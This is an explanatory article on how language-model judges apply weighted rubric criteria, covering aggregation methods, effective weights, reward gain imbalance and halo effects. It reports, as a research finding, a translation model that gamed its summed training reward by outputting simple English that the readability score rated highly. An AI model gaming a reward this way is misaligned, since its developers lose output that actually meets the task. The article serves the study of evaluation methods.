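# Rubric-Based Scoring by Language Models: How Weighted Criteria in a Prompt Become Scores, and Where the Weights Are Ignored

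## How a language model scores a text against a weighted rubric

A large language model is a program that continues text one word or piece of a word at a time. Because these models follow written instructions, people now use them to grade other texts, including student essays, news summaries and, above all, answers from other language models. A model used this way is called a judge. *LLM Judges Can Encode More About Summary Quality Than Their Scores Report* (Haldar, Cho and colleagues, 2026) describes the basic setup, in which the prompt contains a rubric and the text to be graded, and the judge outputs a score from a set range, such as 1 to 5.

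Rubrics come from education. *Autorubric* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026), a paper presenting open-source grading software, keeps teachers' definition of a rubric as a set of criteria, which name what counts, with descriptions of stronger and weaker work. Some criteria are pass or fail, while others have ordered levels, such as 1 to 5. The judge's verdict on one criterion is the criterion score, and the single number for the whole text is the overall score. Many rubrics also give each criterion a stated weight, which expresses its importance as a number ("accuracy 50%") or a label ("essential").

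A judge can score one text on its own or compare two and name the better one. Comparison produced fewer ties in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026). On 7,000 matched pairs, separate scores tied 59.8% of the time and direct comparisons 3.9%. But a comparison doesn't give a teacher a mark for an essay, and *RealMath-Eval* (2026), a study of judges on students' mathematics, lists rubric-based grading among the tasks that need absolute scores. When a judge scores one text, anyone can also check the number against the weights.

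### The weighted sum

A prompt for scoring one text might look like this:

```
Score the essay below on three criteria, each from 1 to 5.

A rubric might give 50% of the weight to accuracy (the factual claims are correct), 30% to clarity (a newcomer to the subject can follow the argument), and 20% to style (the prose is varied and free of cliché).

Essay: [the essay]

End your answer with one line in this form:
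Overall score: [a number from 1.0 to 5.0, one decimal]
```

The usual reading of the percentages is a weighted sum. If xⱼ is the score on criterion j and wⱼ its weight, and the weights add up to 1, the overall score is

S = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₖxₖ = Σ wⱼxⱼ

Take an essay that reads well and gets its facts wrong, with criterion scores of 2 for accuracy, 5 for clarity and 5 for style. Under the weights in the prompt, S = 0.5 × 2 + 0.3 × 5 + 0.2 × 5 = 3.5. Equal weights give 4.0. If accuracy and style trade places, so that the weights are 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5, the same essay earns 4.4. A judge that applies the weights must therefore return three different numbers for one unchanged essay. (It needs the decimal to do so. In whole numbers 4.0 and 4.4 are both 4, and 3.5 may round up to join them.)

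Moving an amount d of weight from style to accuracy changes S by d × (accuracy score − style score). Here that is 0.3 × (2 − 5) = −0.9, which lowers S from 4.4 to 3.5. An essay with the same score on every criterion gets the same S under any weights, so testing whether a judge uses the weights requires texts whose scores differ across criteria.

Weights can also reverse a ranking. Set the polished essay beside a second one that is accurate but plain:

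| Weights (accuracy / clarity / style) | Polished essay (2, 5, 5) | Accurate essay (5, 3, 3) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 / 0.3 / 0.2 | 3.5 | 4.0 |
| equal | 4.0 | 3.7 |
| 0.2 / 0.3 / 0.5 | 4.4 | 3.4 |

Rubrics vary the formula in small ways. With pass/fail criteria, each xⱼ is 0 or 1, and S is the share of the total weight that belongs to criteria the text meets. If the weights do not add up to 1, the grader divides by their total. Some rubrics also give faults negative weights. *An Inspectable LLM Council for Multi-Model Research Answer Aggregation* (2026) uses rubrics with a total of 3,934 criteria, 415 of them negative, and scores each criterion from 0 to 4. In its worked example, two positive criteria with weights 10 and 5 receive scores of 4 and 2, for 50 out of a possible 60 units. Penalties subtract 30, leaving 20 out of 60, or 33.3 out of 100.

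### Explicit, implicit and mixed aggregation

In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained models on medical and scientific questions, using rubric scores as the training signal. They distinguish two ways to compute a weighted score. In explicit aggregation, the judge evaluates each criterion independently, and code computes the weighted sum and divides it by the total weight. In implicit aggregation, the judge sees all the criteria with their weights and returns one overall score. The formula for explicit aggregation includes a weight wⱼ for each criterion, while the formula for implicit aggregation is just a function f of the question, the answer and the list of criteria, where f is the language model, so any weighting happens inside the model.

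The implicit prompt that Gunjal and colleagues used contains no arithmetic. It tells the judge to consider all rubrics "holistically", adds that a response violating several of them should score lower, and requires a whole number from 1 to 10. It gives the weights as the labels Essential, Important, Optional and Pitfall. These labels have no fixed numerical values, so they imply that an essential criterion should matter more than an optional one but don't determine a correct overall score. Converting the labels to numbers by hand also requires a choice. In one of their medical rubrics, on treating a patient with severe acidosis, the essential criterion of recommending a safe dose has weight 5 and an optional remark about the patient's blood values has weight 2, so the first counts 2.5 times as much as the second. For explicit aggregation in the experiments, they set Essential to 1.0 and Optional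 to 0.3, which raises that ratio to about 3.3.

Other implicit prompts leave the weights out. The one in *Judging the Judges* (2026) presents the criteria as a flat list without weights or category labels, and requires a rating from 1 to 5 and nothing else. The relative importance of the criteria therefore depends entirely on the model.

Aggregation is explicit when code computes the weighted sum, so the judge does not need to know the weights. For the benchmark of AI research assistants in *LIFESEARCH* (Wang, Jin and colleagues, 2026), annotators gave each of 4,014 pass/fail criteria a weight between 0 and 1. Code uses the weight, while the judge sees only the label MUST HAVE or NICE TO HAVE, which the annotators recorded separately and which is not used to derive the weight. Explicit aggregation also does not require a separate request for each criterion, although Gunjal and colleagues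 define it that way, and Rao and Callison-Burch make separate requests the default to keep the verdict on one criterion from influencing the next. The judge in the *LLM Council* study scores all of a task's criteria, between 16 and 77 of them, in a single answer. Using code ensures that each score is multiplied by its weight, but criteria with equal weights may not have equal influence on the total. *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* (2026) describes judges whose scores move further on some criteria than on others.

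A third, mixed design has the judge return the criterion scores and the overall score in one answer, for instance "accuracy 2, clarity 5, style 5, overall 3.5". A reader can then redo the weighted sum. If the overall score is 4.0 instead, it matches the plain average, and the reader can replace it with the right number. The order of the scores matters because each token a model generates can depend only on the tokens before it. If the criterion scores come first, the model can use them to produce the overall score. If they come after it, they may only justify it after the fact. Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, make a related point that when a judge scores two texts before comparing them, those scores can serve as an intermediate step of reasoning.

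### How the model produces the number

Language models write in tokens, which may be words, parts of words, punctuation marks or digits. At each step the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and a simple rule picks one. When the answer reaches "Overall score:", most of the probability falls on the digits 1 to 5, and the digit the rule picks is the score.

Suppose the model gives "3" a probability of 0.45, "4" a probability of 0.40 and "5" a probability of 0.15. The most common rule is to report the most likely token, here 3. Sampling a token according to these probabilities would give 4 or 5 more often than 3. A grader with access to the probabilities can also compute the weighted mean, which is 3.7. Haldar and colleagues do this for the tokens "1" to "5" at the first position after the prompt and round the result, which would give 4 here. Wang, Zhang and Choi compared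 the mean with the most likely token across several judges and two sets of human preferences, and the mean picked the preferred text more accurately in 92 of 120 cases.

A model that writes numbers digit by digit produces 3.5 as "3", then a point, then "5", and once it has chosen "4" as the first digit, it can no longer produce 3.5. A grading system that reads only the first token can therefore record wrong scores without anyone noticing. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) reports a check on the open model Qwen2.5-72B, which served as a judge scoring from 0 to 100. Reading the score from the probabilities of the first token would have turned an 85 into an 8, and every text would have fallen below the study's quality threshold, with no error message.

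*Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Feldhus, Baeumel and colleagues, 2026) traced how five open models compute a judgment before they output it. It found that a shared set of components in the middle and later layers forms the judgment, and separate components then convert it into a digit or a word such as "Yes". The conversion can go wrong by itself. One model rated two descriptions of the same scene, a boy jumping into a lake, 3 out of 5 for similarity, but answered "No" when asked whether they were similar. None of the study's five tasks had a weighted rubric, so the finding covers how a finished judgment becomes a token and leaves open how several criteria merge into that judgment.

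Haldar and colleagues report a compatible result for single criteria. They trained simple classifiers on the internal states of two judge models, and in most cases the classifiers predicted expert ratings of news summaries better than the judges' own scores did. The classifiers had an advantage because they were trained on expert ratings and the judges were not. Still, the judges' internal states contained information about summary quality that their scores only partly reflected.

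Nothing in this process forces the model to multiply by the weights. The percentages in the prompt are tokens like any others, and the model's training determines how much they affect the probabilities of the score tokens. That may be the right amount, too little or none. The exception is a model that writes out the sum, such as "1.0 + 1.5 + 1.0 = 3.5", in its visible answer or in reasoning before it, because it then only has to copy the result. A prompt that permits only a rating prevents this, unless the model reasons separately first.

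A model can often do a short sum without writing out the steps. *All for One* (Mamidanna, Rai and colleagues, 2025) gave the small open model Llama-3-8B problems such as 42 + 20 − 15 and took the next token as its answer. The model solved 99.4% of three-number additions and 93.7% of two-number multiplications, but only 29.6% of problems of the form A − B + C. *Efficient numeracy in language models through single-token number embeddings* (2025) found that models with little or no written reasoning were excellent at addition and averages, but none of the non-reasoning models scored above 60% on multiplication by the study's accuracy measure. A judge may therefore compute a plain average more easily than a weighted one, which requires multiplication.

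Both studies put the numbers and the operation in the prompt. A judge has to form the criterion scores first, then treat "50%" as an instruction to calculate, even though the prompt may not ask for a calculation. This is probably a bigger obstacle than arithmetic ability, since the multiplications in a rubric are small and models have improved a great deal since 2025.

### Where the scores go

Benchmarks are the most visible use. LIFESEARCH ranks twelve research assistants by their weighted scores, and the best, GPT-5.6 Sol, reaches 63.4%. In education, Rao and Callison-Burch had a judge mark answers from a set of 1,240 student responses to college chemistry questions. The judge agreed with the human graders on 78.0% of individual criteria, or 80.7% after seeing five marked examples. The data didn't include weights, so Rao and Callison-Burch estimated them from the totals that teaching assistants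 had awarded. The estimated weights were close to whole numbers and, for three of the four questions, explained at least 98.5% of the variation in the totals, as one would expect if the teaching assistants were adding up fixed points. Students graded by a judge presumably assume that it adds up points the same way.

The other two uses feed back into AI systems. Developers rank candidate texts by score and keep the best as training data, or they use the score as the reward in reinforcement learning, where a model tries many answers and training makes the high-scoring kind more likely. A wrong weight then affects what the model learns as well as the grade. *Not All Criteria Matter* (Yang, Pan and colleagues, 2026) gives a simple example. One answer correctly names Paris as the capital of France. Another gets the capital wrong but has a heading and a friendly closing. If each of these three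 features is a pass/fail criterion with equal weight, the wrong answer scores two thirds and the correct one scores one third. Training on that reward would teach a model to favor headings and friendly closings over correctness. The correct answer wins if correctness carries more than half of the total weight.

Yang and colleagues also measured how the weights affect training. For every pair of criteria in a rubric, they asked a model which mattered more, then turned the answers into weights. Training with equally weighted rewards raised the small model Qwen2.5-3B from 16.7% to 19.1% on AlpacaEval 2.0, a test of how often a judge prefers the model's answers, corrected for length. Training with the new weights raised it to 23.5%. The stronger Qwen3-4B rose from 42.1% to 43.7% with equal weights and to 46.4% with the new ones. Code applied the weights in all these runs, so the differences indicate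 how much the weighting matters when it is certain to take effect, which it is not with implicit aggregation.

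## Why a stated weight can differ from a criterion's real influence

Even when code computes the weighted sum and accuracy carries 50% of the weight, accuracy can have almost no effect on which essays score highest. If the judge gives nearly every essay a 4 for accuracy, that criterion adds 2 points to nearly every total, and the differences between totals come mostly from clarity and style.

### The effective weight

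A criterion's effective weight is the share of the variation in overall scores that it accounts for. The idea comes from educational measurement. *Ratings and rankings* (Paruolo, Saisana and Saltelli, 2011) credits it to the psychometricians Stanley and Wang, who introduced it in 1968.

The calculation starts from the variance of the overall score, Var(S), which measures how widely the scores of a set of texts scatter around their mean. (It is the square of the standard deviation.) The covariance of two quantities, written Cov, measures how far they rise and fall together, and the covariance of a quantity with itself is its variance. Because S = Σ wⱼxⱼ,

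Var(S) = Cov(S, S) = Cov(Σ wⱼxⱼ, S) = Σ wⱼ Cov(xⱼ, S)

Each criterion contributes one term to the last sum. Dividing that term by the total gives the effective weight:

eⱼ = wⱼ Cov(xⱼ, S) / Var(S)

The terms add up to Var(S), so the effective weights add up to 1. Writing out the covariance shows what they depend on:

Cov(xⱼ, S) = wⱼ Var(xⱼ) + Σ wᵢ Cov(xᵢ, xⱼ), summed over the other criteria i

A criterion gains influence from a larger stated weight, from a wider spread of its own scores, and from rising and falling with the other criteria. If the criteria are uncorrelated, the second part vanishes and eⱼ is proportional to (wⱼσⱼ)², where σⱼ is the standard deviation of the scores on criterion j. Here is the calculation for the essay rubric, with a judge whose accuracy scores hardly vary:

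| Criterion | Stated weight | Standard deviation | Weight × standard deviation | Squared | Effective weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.15 | 0.0225 | 13% |
| Clarity | 0.3 | 1.0 | 0.30 | 0.0900 | 53% |
| Style | 0.2 | 1.2 | 0.24 | 0.0576 | 34% |

Accuracy has half of the stated weight and the least influence, because nearly every text gets the same accuracy score.

Equal spreads would restore the order of the weights but not their exact percentages. *Nominal and Effective Weights of Composite Accountability Ratings* (Shear and Nath, 2024) points out that the formula squares the weights of uncorrelated criteria. With equal standard deviations, stated weights of 50/30/20 become effective weights of about 66/24/10. Comparing the order and rough size of the two sets therefore makes more sense than expecting them to match.

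Shear and Nath studied Colorado's high school ratings and found a reversal like the one in the table, in which the indicator with the largest stated weight had the smallest effective weight. The state gives 30% of the weight to students' achievement, 40% to their growth over time and 30% to their readiness for college or work. Growth has the largest weight because officials consider it the better measure of what a school contributes. But across 420 high schools, growth scores varied least, with a standard deviation of 12.9 points, against 21.8 for achievement and 19.2 for readiness. The effective weights were 38.8% for achievement, 28.7% for growth and 32.5% for readiness.

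A mismatch like this isn't necessarily a mistake. Paruolo and colleagues note that the ratio of two stated weights is a rate of exchange. With weights of 0.5 and 0.2, one more point for accuracy makes up for 2.5 fewer points for style, however widely the scores on each criterion vary. An essay whose accuracy score falls from 4 to 1 loses 1.5 points overall, even in a class where this almost never happens. The stated weight determines how much a fault lowers the score, while the effective weight depends on how common such faults are in a particular set of texts. The effective weight would therefore rise if the same judge used the same rubric to grade a less accurate class. Shear and Nath likewise don't consider the Colorado ratings wrong, though they warn that people who treat the stated weights as measures of influence may draw the wrong conclusions.

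If a judge's overall scores barely vary with accuracy, the judge may have ignored the 50% weight on accuracy, or it may have applied that weight exactly to texts that are about equally accurate. Someone testing the judge can't tell which happened from the overall scores alone.

### When criteria rise and fall together

Correlation between criteria can change their influence even when their scores are equally spread out. Paruolo and colleagues imagine a dean who rates faculty members on publications, teaching and administrative work, with equal weights and equal variances. If teaching and administrative work have a correlation of 0.7 and publications are unrelated to both, the formula above gives publications an effective weight of 23% and the other two 39% each. Teaching and administrative work have more influence because faculty members who score high on one tend to score high on the other,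 so the two tend to move the total in the same direction.

Negative correlations have the opposite effect. If longer answers score higher on completeness and lower on concision, the two criteria partly cancel, and the one with the smaller weight can end up with a negative effective weight. Paruolo and colleagues object to this measure because a share can't be negative. They prefer to measure how much the variance of the total would shrink, on average, if one criterion were held fixed. The simpler formula is adequate for rubrics whose criterion scores mostly rise together.

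In the extreme case, the criterion scores are perfectly correlated and have the same mean and spread. Each text's scores are then the same on every criterion, so its overall score is the same whatever the weights. No test on those texts can reveal whether a judge used the weights. Comparing the effective weights with the stated weights doesn't help, because they would match exactly for any choice of weights. If the scores are perfectly correlated but have different means or spreads, changing the weights changes the overall scores but not the ranking, as long as the weights are positive.

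Tests of whether a judge follows the stated weights become weak when criterion scores are strongly correlated, even if the correlation isn't perfect. Suppose three criteria have the same mean and a standard deviation of one point, with weights of 0.5 for accuracy, 0.2 for style and 0.3 for the third. If the criteria are uncorrelated, swapping the weights of accuracy and style changes the overall score by an amount with a standard deviation of 0.42 points. If every pair has a correlation of 0.9, that standard deviation is only 0.13 points, and a judge restricted to whole numbers would usually round the change away. The halo effect makes criterion scores more correlated.

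### Criteria that almost every text meets

The accuracy scores in the worked example are invented, but scores on important criteria often do vary little, because competent writers and models rarely fail them. In *Evaluating LLMs as Agentic Workflow Executors in Real-World Customer Support Skills*, Laskar, Singh and colleagues (2026) had five judges score 17 models on simulated customer-support conversations. On a scale from 1 to 5, the models' average scores ran from 3.44 to 4.68 for guardrail compliance (staying within the limits set on the agent) and from 1.56 to 4.23 for communication quality. In an equally weighted average of the two, the gap between the highest and lowest communication scores would count about twice as much as the same gap for compliance.

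Laskar and colleagues passed a conversation only if it scored at least 4 for compliance and met several other conditions, rather than averaging the scores. A rare but serious failure therefore decides the result, which it might not do if the criteria were only weighted.

A criterion can't affect a ranking much, whatever its weight, if every text gets nearly the same score on it. For example, in *Enabling Multi-Agent Systems as Learning Designers* (2025), a comparison of AI systems that design learning activities, the judge scored every system near the maximum on criteria such as inclusivity.

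The spread of scores can also shrink during training. *Reward-Adaptive Co-Evolution of Policy and Rubric* (2026) tracked rubric scores while a model trained on them. In some groups of answers to the same question, every answer got the same score, which gave the model nothing to learn from. The model had learned to satisfy the rubric, so every answer scored at least 0.8 out of 1 in 95.5% of these groups, and 0.2 or less in only 2.2%. A criterion can therefore start training with a large effective weight and end with almost none, even though its stated weight stays the same.

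When the sum is a training reward, the criterion with the widest spread can outweigh the others. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) is a training method that reinforces answers scoring above the average of their group. In *MO-GRPO*, Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2025) proved that GRPO's training signal correlates more strongly with rewards that vary more. Two independent rewards with standard deviations of 1 and 5, as in their simulation, have effective weights of about 4% and 96%.

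Ichihara and colleagues then trained small models to translate English into Japanese, using the sum of an automatic accuracy score and an automatic readability score as the reward. The readability score varied more. With Llama-3.2-3B, readability rose from 0.67 to 0.90 while accuracy fell from 0.65 to 0.60, and the model sometimes returned simple English instead of Japanese, which the readability formula scored at 0.99. A separate judge preferred the trained model's translations to the original model's only 35.6% of the time. The researchers corrected this by standardizing each reward before adding them, subtracting its mean within the group and dividing by its standard deviation. Accuracy then reached 0.66 and readability 0.69, and the judge preferred the trained model 68.8% of the time.

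### Reward gain imbalance

A criterion's spread also depends on how sharply the judge separates texts that meet it from texts that don't. *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* studies judges that answer "Yes" or "No" for each criterion. The score Dₖ on criterion k is the logarithm of the probability of "Yes" minus the logarithm of the probability of "No", so a confident yes gives a large positive number and a hesitant one a number near zero. The study defines the reward gain Δₖ as the mean score of texts that truly meet the criterion minus the mean score of texts that don't. Every score then splits into three parts:

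Dₖ = aₖ + ΔₖYₖ + εₖ

Here Yₖ is 1 if the text meets the criterion and 0 if it doesn't, aₖ is the mean score of texts that don't meet it, and εₖ is the remaining deviation. Meeting criterion k adds wₖΔₖ to the total on average, so equal weights give equal contributions only if the gains Δₖ are also equal.

The gains differ widely between criteria. With the small open model Mistral-7B as the judge, on a dataset with correct labels for every criterion, the gains averaged 22.0 with a standard deviation of 9.3. A criterion one standard deviation above the average therefore adds about 2.5 times as much as one that is one standard deviation below it. Converting the scores to 0 or 1 doesn't make the gains equal, because judges make more mistakes on some criteria than on others. After conversion, the gains average 0.71 with a standard deviation of 0.37, and the same comparison gives a ratio of about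 3.2.

Unequal gains can reverse a ranking. Suppose three equally weighted criteria have gains of 10, 10 and 25. Meeting the first two adds 20 units to an answer's score, and meeting only the third adds 25, so the answer that meets fewer criteria ranks higher. Mistral-7B's scores ranked pairs of answers correctly 99.00% of the time when unequal gains favored the better answer, and 86.44% of the time when they favored the worse one.

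Correcting the scores by rescaling them so that every criterion has a gain of 1 made the rankings worse in the study, even though it used the correct labels, which a grader normally lacks. Dividing by a small gain magnifies the noise. For example, if two criteria each have deviations of about 2 units but gains of 20 and 4, rescaling turns the deviations into about 0.1 and 0.5.

The proposed alternative, Dual-Center Clipping, needs no labels. For each question, it pools the scores of all candidate answers on all criteria, splits them into a low and a high cluster, and finds the median of each. Any score below the low median moves up to it, and any score above the high median moves down to it. This limits how far any one criterion can separate two answers. The table gives the percentage of groups of answers that each method ranked entirely correctly:

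| Judge and dataset | Original scores | Equalized gains | Clipped scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, PointRubric | 75.30 | 70.26 | 77.22 |
| Mistral-7B, RubricHub-6 | 14.87 | 12.39 | 16.11 |
| Qwen3.6-27B, PointRubric | 84.89 | 79.14 | 85.37 |
| Qwen3.6-27B, RubricHub-6 | 36.99 | 21.95 | 42.12 |

Most of the improvements from clipping are small. For Qwen3.6-27B on PointRubric, the improvement is two groups out of 417, and replacing Mistral-7B with the better judge helped much more than clipping did. Clipping made a larger difference in training. Mistral-7B scored 43.3 out of 100 on a writing benchmark before training, 45.8 after training on the original scores, and 52.2 after training on clipped scores.

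Multiplying a judge's scores by the stated weights may not improve the ranking, even when those weights define the correct one. In the study's test of this, PointRubric's "hard" criteria had a weight of 3 and its "soft" criteria a weight of 1, and the correct ranking used the same weights. Compared with equal weights, applying them to the judge's scores improved the ranking in four of ten combinations of judge and scoring method, worsened it in four and made no difference in two.

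### Checking a rubric's weights

Anyone with the criterion scores can check for these problems in a few lines of code. A report on a rubric should list each criterion's mean, standard deviation and effective weight beside its stated weight, along with the correlations between criteria, all calculated on the texts the judge graded. The check is impossible if only the overall scores exist, as with implicit aggregation.

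Standardizing the criterion scores is one way to correct effective weights that look wrong. In Colorado it would have moved the high-school weights to 30.3%, 40.7% and 29.0%, very close to the stated ones. But a school's rating would then depend on how other schools did that year. With a language-model judge, standardizing also enlarges tiny differences on a criterion that nearly every text meets, and those differences may be mostly noise.

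The standard deviation can't distinguish noise from real differences. A judge that flips a coin for every text produces the same spread of passes and fails as a perfect judge does when half the texts meet the criterion. *RAR^2* (2026) separates them by having the judge grade each answer several times. Disagreement between verdicts on the same answer is noise, and differences between the answers' average verdicts are real if they exceed this noise. On HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with rubrics written by physicians, criteria with unstable verdicts made up more than 40% of the training signal. Dropping the unreliable criteria during training raised average test scores from 30.6% to 33.7% for a small model and from 43.9% to 47.5% for a larger one.

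Grading a sample of texts several times, at the settings the judge will use in practice, shows how much of each criterion's spread is noise. Making the judge always pick its most likely token is no substitute for repeated grading. In *RAR^2*, it made the verdicts more stable but lowered their agreement with experts by more than 15%.

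## Whether the criterion scores are really separate

Weights matter only when the criterion scores differ. If a judge gives a well-written but inaccurate essay a low accuracy score and high scores for everything else, the weights determine how much the inaccuracy lowers the total. If the quality of the prose also raises the accuracy score, part of that difference disappears before any weight applies, and computing the weighted sum correctly can't restore it.

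A simple model gives the size of the loss. Suppose a judge moves each criterion score xⱼ a fraction h of the way toward the text's own average, x̄. The score becomes x̄ + (1 − h)(xⱼ − x̄), and because the weights add up to 1, the overall score becomes

S′ = x̄ + (1 − h)(S − x̄)

Changing the weights has only 1 − h times its full effect. The polished essay with scores of 2, 5 and 5 has an average of 4. With h = 0.5, its scores become 3, 4.5 and 4.5, and swapping the weights of accuracy and style changes the overall score by 0.45 points instead of 0.9. Under the 50/30/20 weights, the accurate but plain essay, with scores of 5, 3 and 3, ranks above the polished one only when h is below 0.6, even though accuracy carries half the weight.

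### Halo in human raters

Psychologists call this pull the halo effect, in which a general impression, or the score on one criterion, influences the scores on the others. Thorndike (1920), in *A Constant Error in Psychological Ratings*, found that raters' scores for supposedly different qualities rose and fell together, and described the raters as "unable to treat an individual as a compound of separate qualities".

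Scores can also rise and fall together without rater bias, since a skilled writer's essay may really be accurate, clear and elegant. *Detecting Illusory Halo Effects in Rater-Mediated Assessment* (Eckes and Jin, 2022) distinguishes illusory halo, which comes from the rater's bias, from true halo, which comes from actual overlap between the criteria.

One way to separate illusory halo from true halo is to compare raters who score one criterion with raters who score several. Lai, Wolfe and Vickers did this in *Differentiation of Illusory and True Halo in Writing Scores*, using six groups of raters and the same expository writing task. Raters in four groups scored a single criterion, those in a fifth scored several, and those in the sixth gave one overall score. Illusory halo appeared when one rater scored several criteria. But even at best, the criterion scores contained only two distinguishable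 factors, so a rubric with five criteria may measure fewer than five things.

*Procedures in employment psychology*, a manual from the 1920s, notes that raters show less halo if they rate everyone on one ability before moving on to the next. This is still the usual remedy, and its nearest equivalent for a language model is a separate call for each criterion.

### How an earlier score can pull on a later one

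When a judge returns several criterion scores in one answer, halo can also arise because each score can influence the ones after it. After "accuracy 2", a low clarity score may become more probable even if the essay is clear. This is a form of anchoring, the tendency of an estimate to stay close to an earlier number.

Stureborg, Alikaniotis and Suhara (2024), in *Large Language Models are Inconsistent and Biased Evaluators*, had GPT-4 score news summaries on four criteria in a single answer, starting with coherence and then consistency (agreement with the source article). GPT-4's scores on these two criteria correlated at 0.979, compared with 0.315 for human raters. Anchoring on the first score probably doesn't explain the whole gap. The human raters gave most summaries a high consistency score, and scores clustered near the top of a scale tend to correlate weakly with other scores.

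A second experiment changed only the order of the criteria, which had a small effect. The rank correlation between GPT-3.5-Turbo's coherence scores and the experts' scores was 0.400 when coherence came first, and 0.391, 0.359 and 0.368 when it came second, third and fourth. Both models are now several generations old.

*Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues, 2026) tested how a score already in the prompt affects newer models. Eight models scored 20 fixed texts from 0 to 5, with and without a note that described the text as a revision and gave an attempt number and a prior score. The prior score was a random number below 4, so it contained no information about the text. The note lowered the average score of seven models, by 0.71 points for Claude 4.5 Sonnet, 0.41 for GPT-4.1 and 0.03 for Llama-3.3-70B. Neither step-by-step reasoning nor a warning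 to disregard the note reduced the effect in the one combination of model and task used to test remedies.

This only partly supports anchoring between criteria, because the note contained more than a number and its score was for the whole text rather than for one criterion. In a closer analysis of selected models, adding the note shifted the score probabilities markedly, but changing the number made comparatively little difference. In a halo effect, the later score would have to follow the value of the earlier one. A test on industry data came closer to showing this, as a wrong label in the note changed 10.18% of correct classifications to that same wrong label.

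### Twelve judges of student essays

In *LLM Judges as Raters*, Sunkavalli (2026) measured halo in a pre-registered audit, meaning that the hypotheses and analysis rules were fixed before data collection. The main corpus was 977 Portuguese practice essays for ENEM, Brazil's national secondary school exam. ENEM graders score five competencies from 0 to 200 each. The second corpus was 1,400 English essays from ASAP, a 2012 automated scoring competition. Twelve models from Anthropic, Amazon, Meta and Qwen scored each essay three times, except that one model became unavailable before the English essays. For ENEM, the models returned all five scores in one short answer, with no room to reason first.

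To measure halo, Sunkavalli fitted a Rasch model, which predicts each criterion score from the essay's overall quality, the judge's severity and the criterion's difficulty. The residual is the actual score minus the prediction. If the model predicts 120 for both grammar and argument and the judge gives 160 for both, both residuals are positive. When a judge's residuals for different criteria tend to be high or low together, something other than the essay's estimated quality is moving the scores together. The halo statistic is the average correlation between residuals over all pairs of criteria.

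It averaged .26 across the twelve judges and ranged from .15 to .49. The pre-registered comparison was with human raters who had scored several traits of the essays in two ASAP sets. Their average was .15, so the judges seemed more prone to halo, but they cleared the required margin of .10 by only .016. The comparison also set Portuguese competencies against English traits. When Sunkavalli had the judges score the same traits of the same English essays, the result reversed:

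| Essays | Judges' median halo (range) | The two human raters |
|---|---|---|
| ASAP set 7 | .19 (.07 to .36) | .36 and .47 |
| ASAP set 8 | .37 (.27 to .58) | .53 and .59 |

No judge showed more halo than the more halo-prone human rater in either set. But the human figures rose from between .00 and .26, when Sunkavalli fitted the model to the human scores alone, to between .36 and .59 when the judges' scores were included. This is likely because eleven judges dominate the joint estimate of an essay's quality. A human who disagrees with them about the whole essay then gets residuals of the same sign on every trait, which raises the halo statistic even if the human is right. Sunkavalli considers the question unresolved. The audit provides no good evidence that judges show more halo than trained humans, and it doesn't establish that they show less.

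The judges differed far more clearly in severity. Llama 3.3 70B scored the ENEM essays 30 points higher than the human reference on average, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored them 189 points lower, a spread of 219 points. Every judge's correlation with the human scores still fell between .47 and .56. Correlation doesn't measure severity, because subtracting 100 points from every essay leaves the ranking and the correlation unchanged. On the English essays, the harshest and most lenient judges differed by 15 to 33% of the score range, while two trained human raters differed by about 1%.

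A judge that takes 40 points off every grammar score lowers every total by the same amount and leaves the ranking unchanged, so severity doesn't interfere with the weights as halo does. Severity does matter when the mark itself has consequences. With a pass mark of 600, 56% of all essays passed under the human reference but failed under the harsh judge Nova Lite. Correcting for the judge's average severity, estimated from 100 human-scored essays, reduced this to 10%, but another 16% then passed when they should have failed. Asking for one overall score instead of five competency scores also shifted severity, by −0.79 to +0.41 standard deviations depending on the judge, so explicit and implicit aggregation can produce different marks even if the weighting is the same.

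### Two judges of news summaries

Haldar and colleagues removed anchoring between criteria by putting each criterion in its own prompt. Their judges, Gemma 3 and Qwen 3.5, scored 1,600 summaries from SummEval, the benchmark Stureborg and colleagues used. They scored each summary on SummEval's four criteria, including fluency (the quality of individual sentences) and relevance (the choice of important content). Three experts and five crowd workers had already rated every summary.

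For each source of scores, Haldar and colleagues compared every pair of criteria using Krippendorff's α, which is 1 when two sets of scores are identical, about 0 when they agree no more than by chance, and negative when they disagree systematically.

| Source | Mean α over the six pairs | Mean α ignoring signs | Criteria that go together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 0.05 | 0.27 | Coherence with relevance (0.52), consistency with fluency (0.43) |
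| Gemma 3 | 0.10 | 0.34 | Most strongly coherence with fluency (0.53) |
| Qwen 3.5 | 0.06 | 0.21 | Coherence, fluency and relevance, weakly (0.23 to 0.28) |
| Crowd workers | 0.45 | 0.45 | All four (0.36 to 0.57) |

By this measure, the judges separated the criteria about as sharply as the experts did, while the crowd workers gave nearly the same score on all four criteria. But the judges grouped the criteria differently from the experts. Gemma's scores for consistency and fluency, which the experts tended to score alike, had an α of −0.42.

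These figures don't quite show that the criteria vary independently, because α depends on how high the scores are as well as on whether they rise and fall together. If fluency were always two points below consistency, the correlation would be perfect but α could still be low. The experts gave about 90% of summaries a 4 or 5 on both consistency and fluency, but only 49% on coherence and 69% on relevance, which may explain part of the grouping in their scores. Ordinary correlations between the judges' criterion scores would test for halo more directly.

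Evidence also comes from the judges' internal states, which Haldar and colleagues examined with sparse autoencoders. These tools break each state into many features, only a few of which are active at a time. The researchers looked for features that were active mainly on summaries experts had rated well, or mainly on those experts had rated badly. They found 42 to 87 per criterion in one late layer of Gemma and 44 to 75 in Qwen. When they shuffled the expert ratings, they found only 2 to 5. They also repeated the selection on two random halves of the summaries. The two sets of features for the same criterion overlapped by 86% in Gemma and 83% in Qwen, while sets for different criteria overlapped by 62% in Gemma and 40% in Qwen. The judges' internal states therefore distinguish the criteria, although the criteria share many features.

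The classifiers trained on these internal states usually matched the experts better than the judges' own scores did, and their advantage was largest on fluency. The judges' fluency scores had an α of −0.42 (Gemma) and −0.11 (Qwen) with the experts' ratings, while classifiers using the fluency features reached 0.56 and 0.60.

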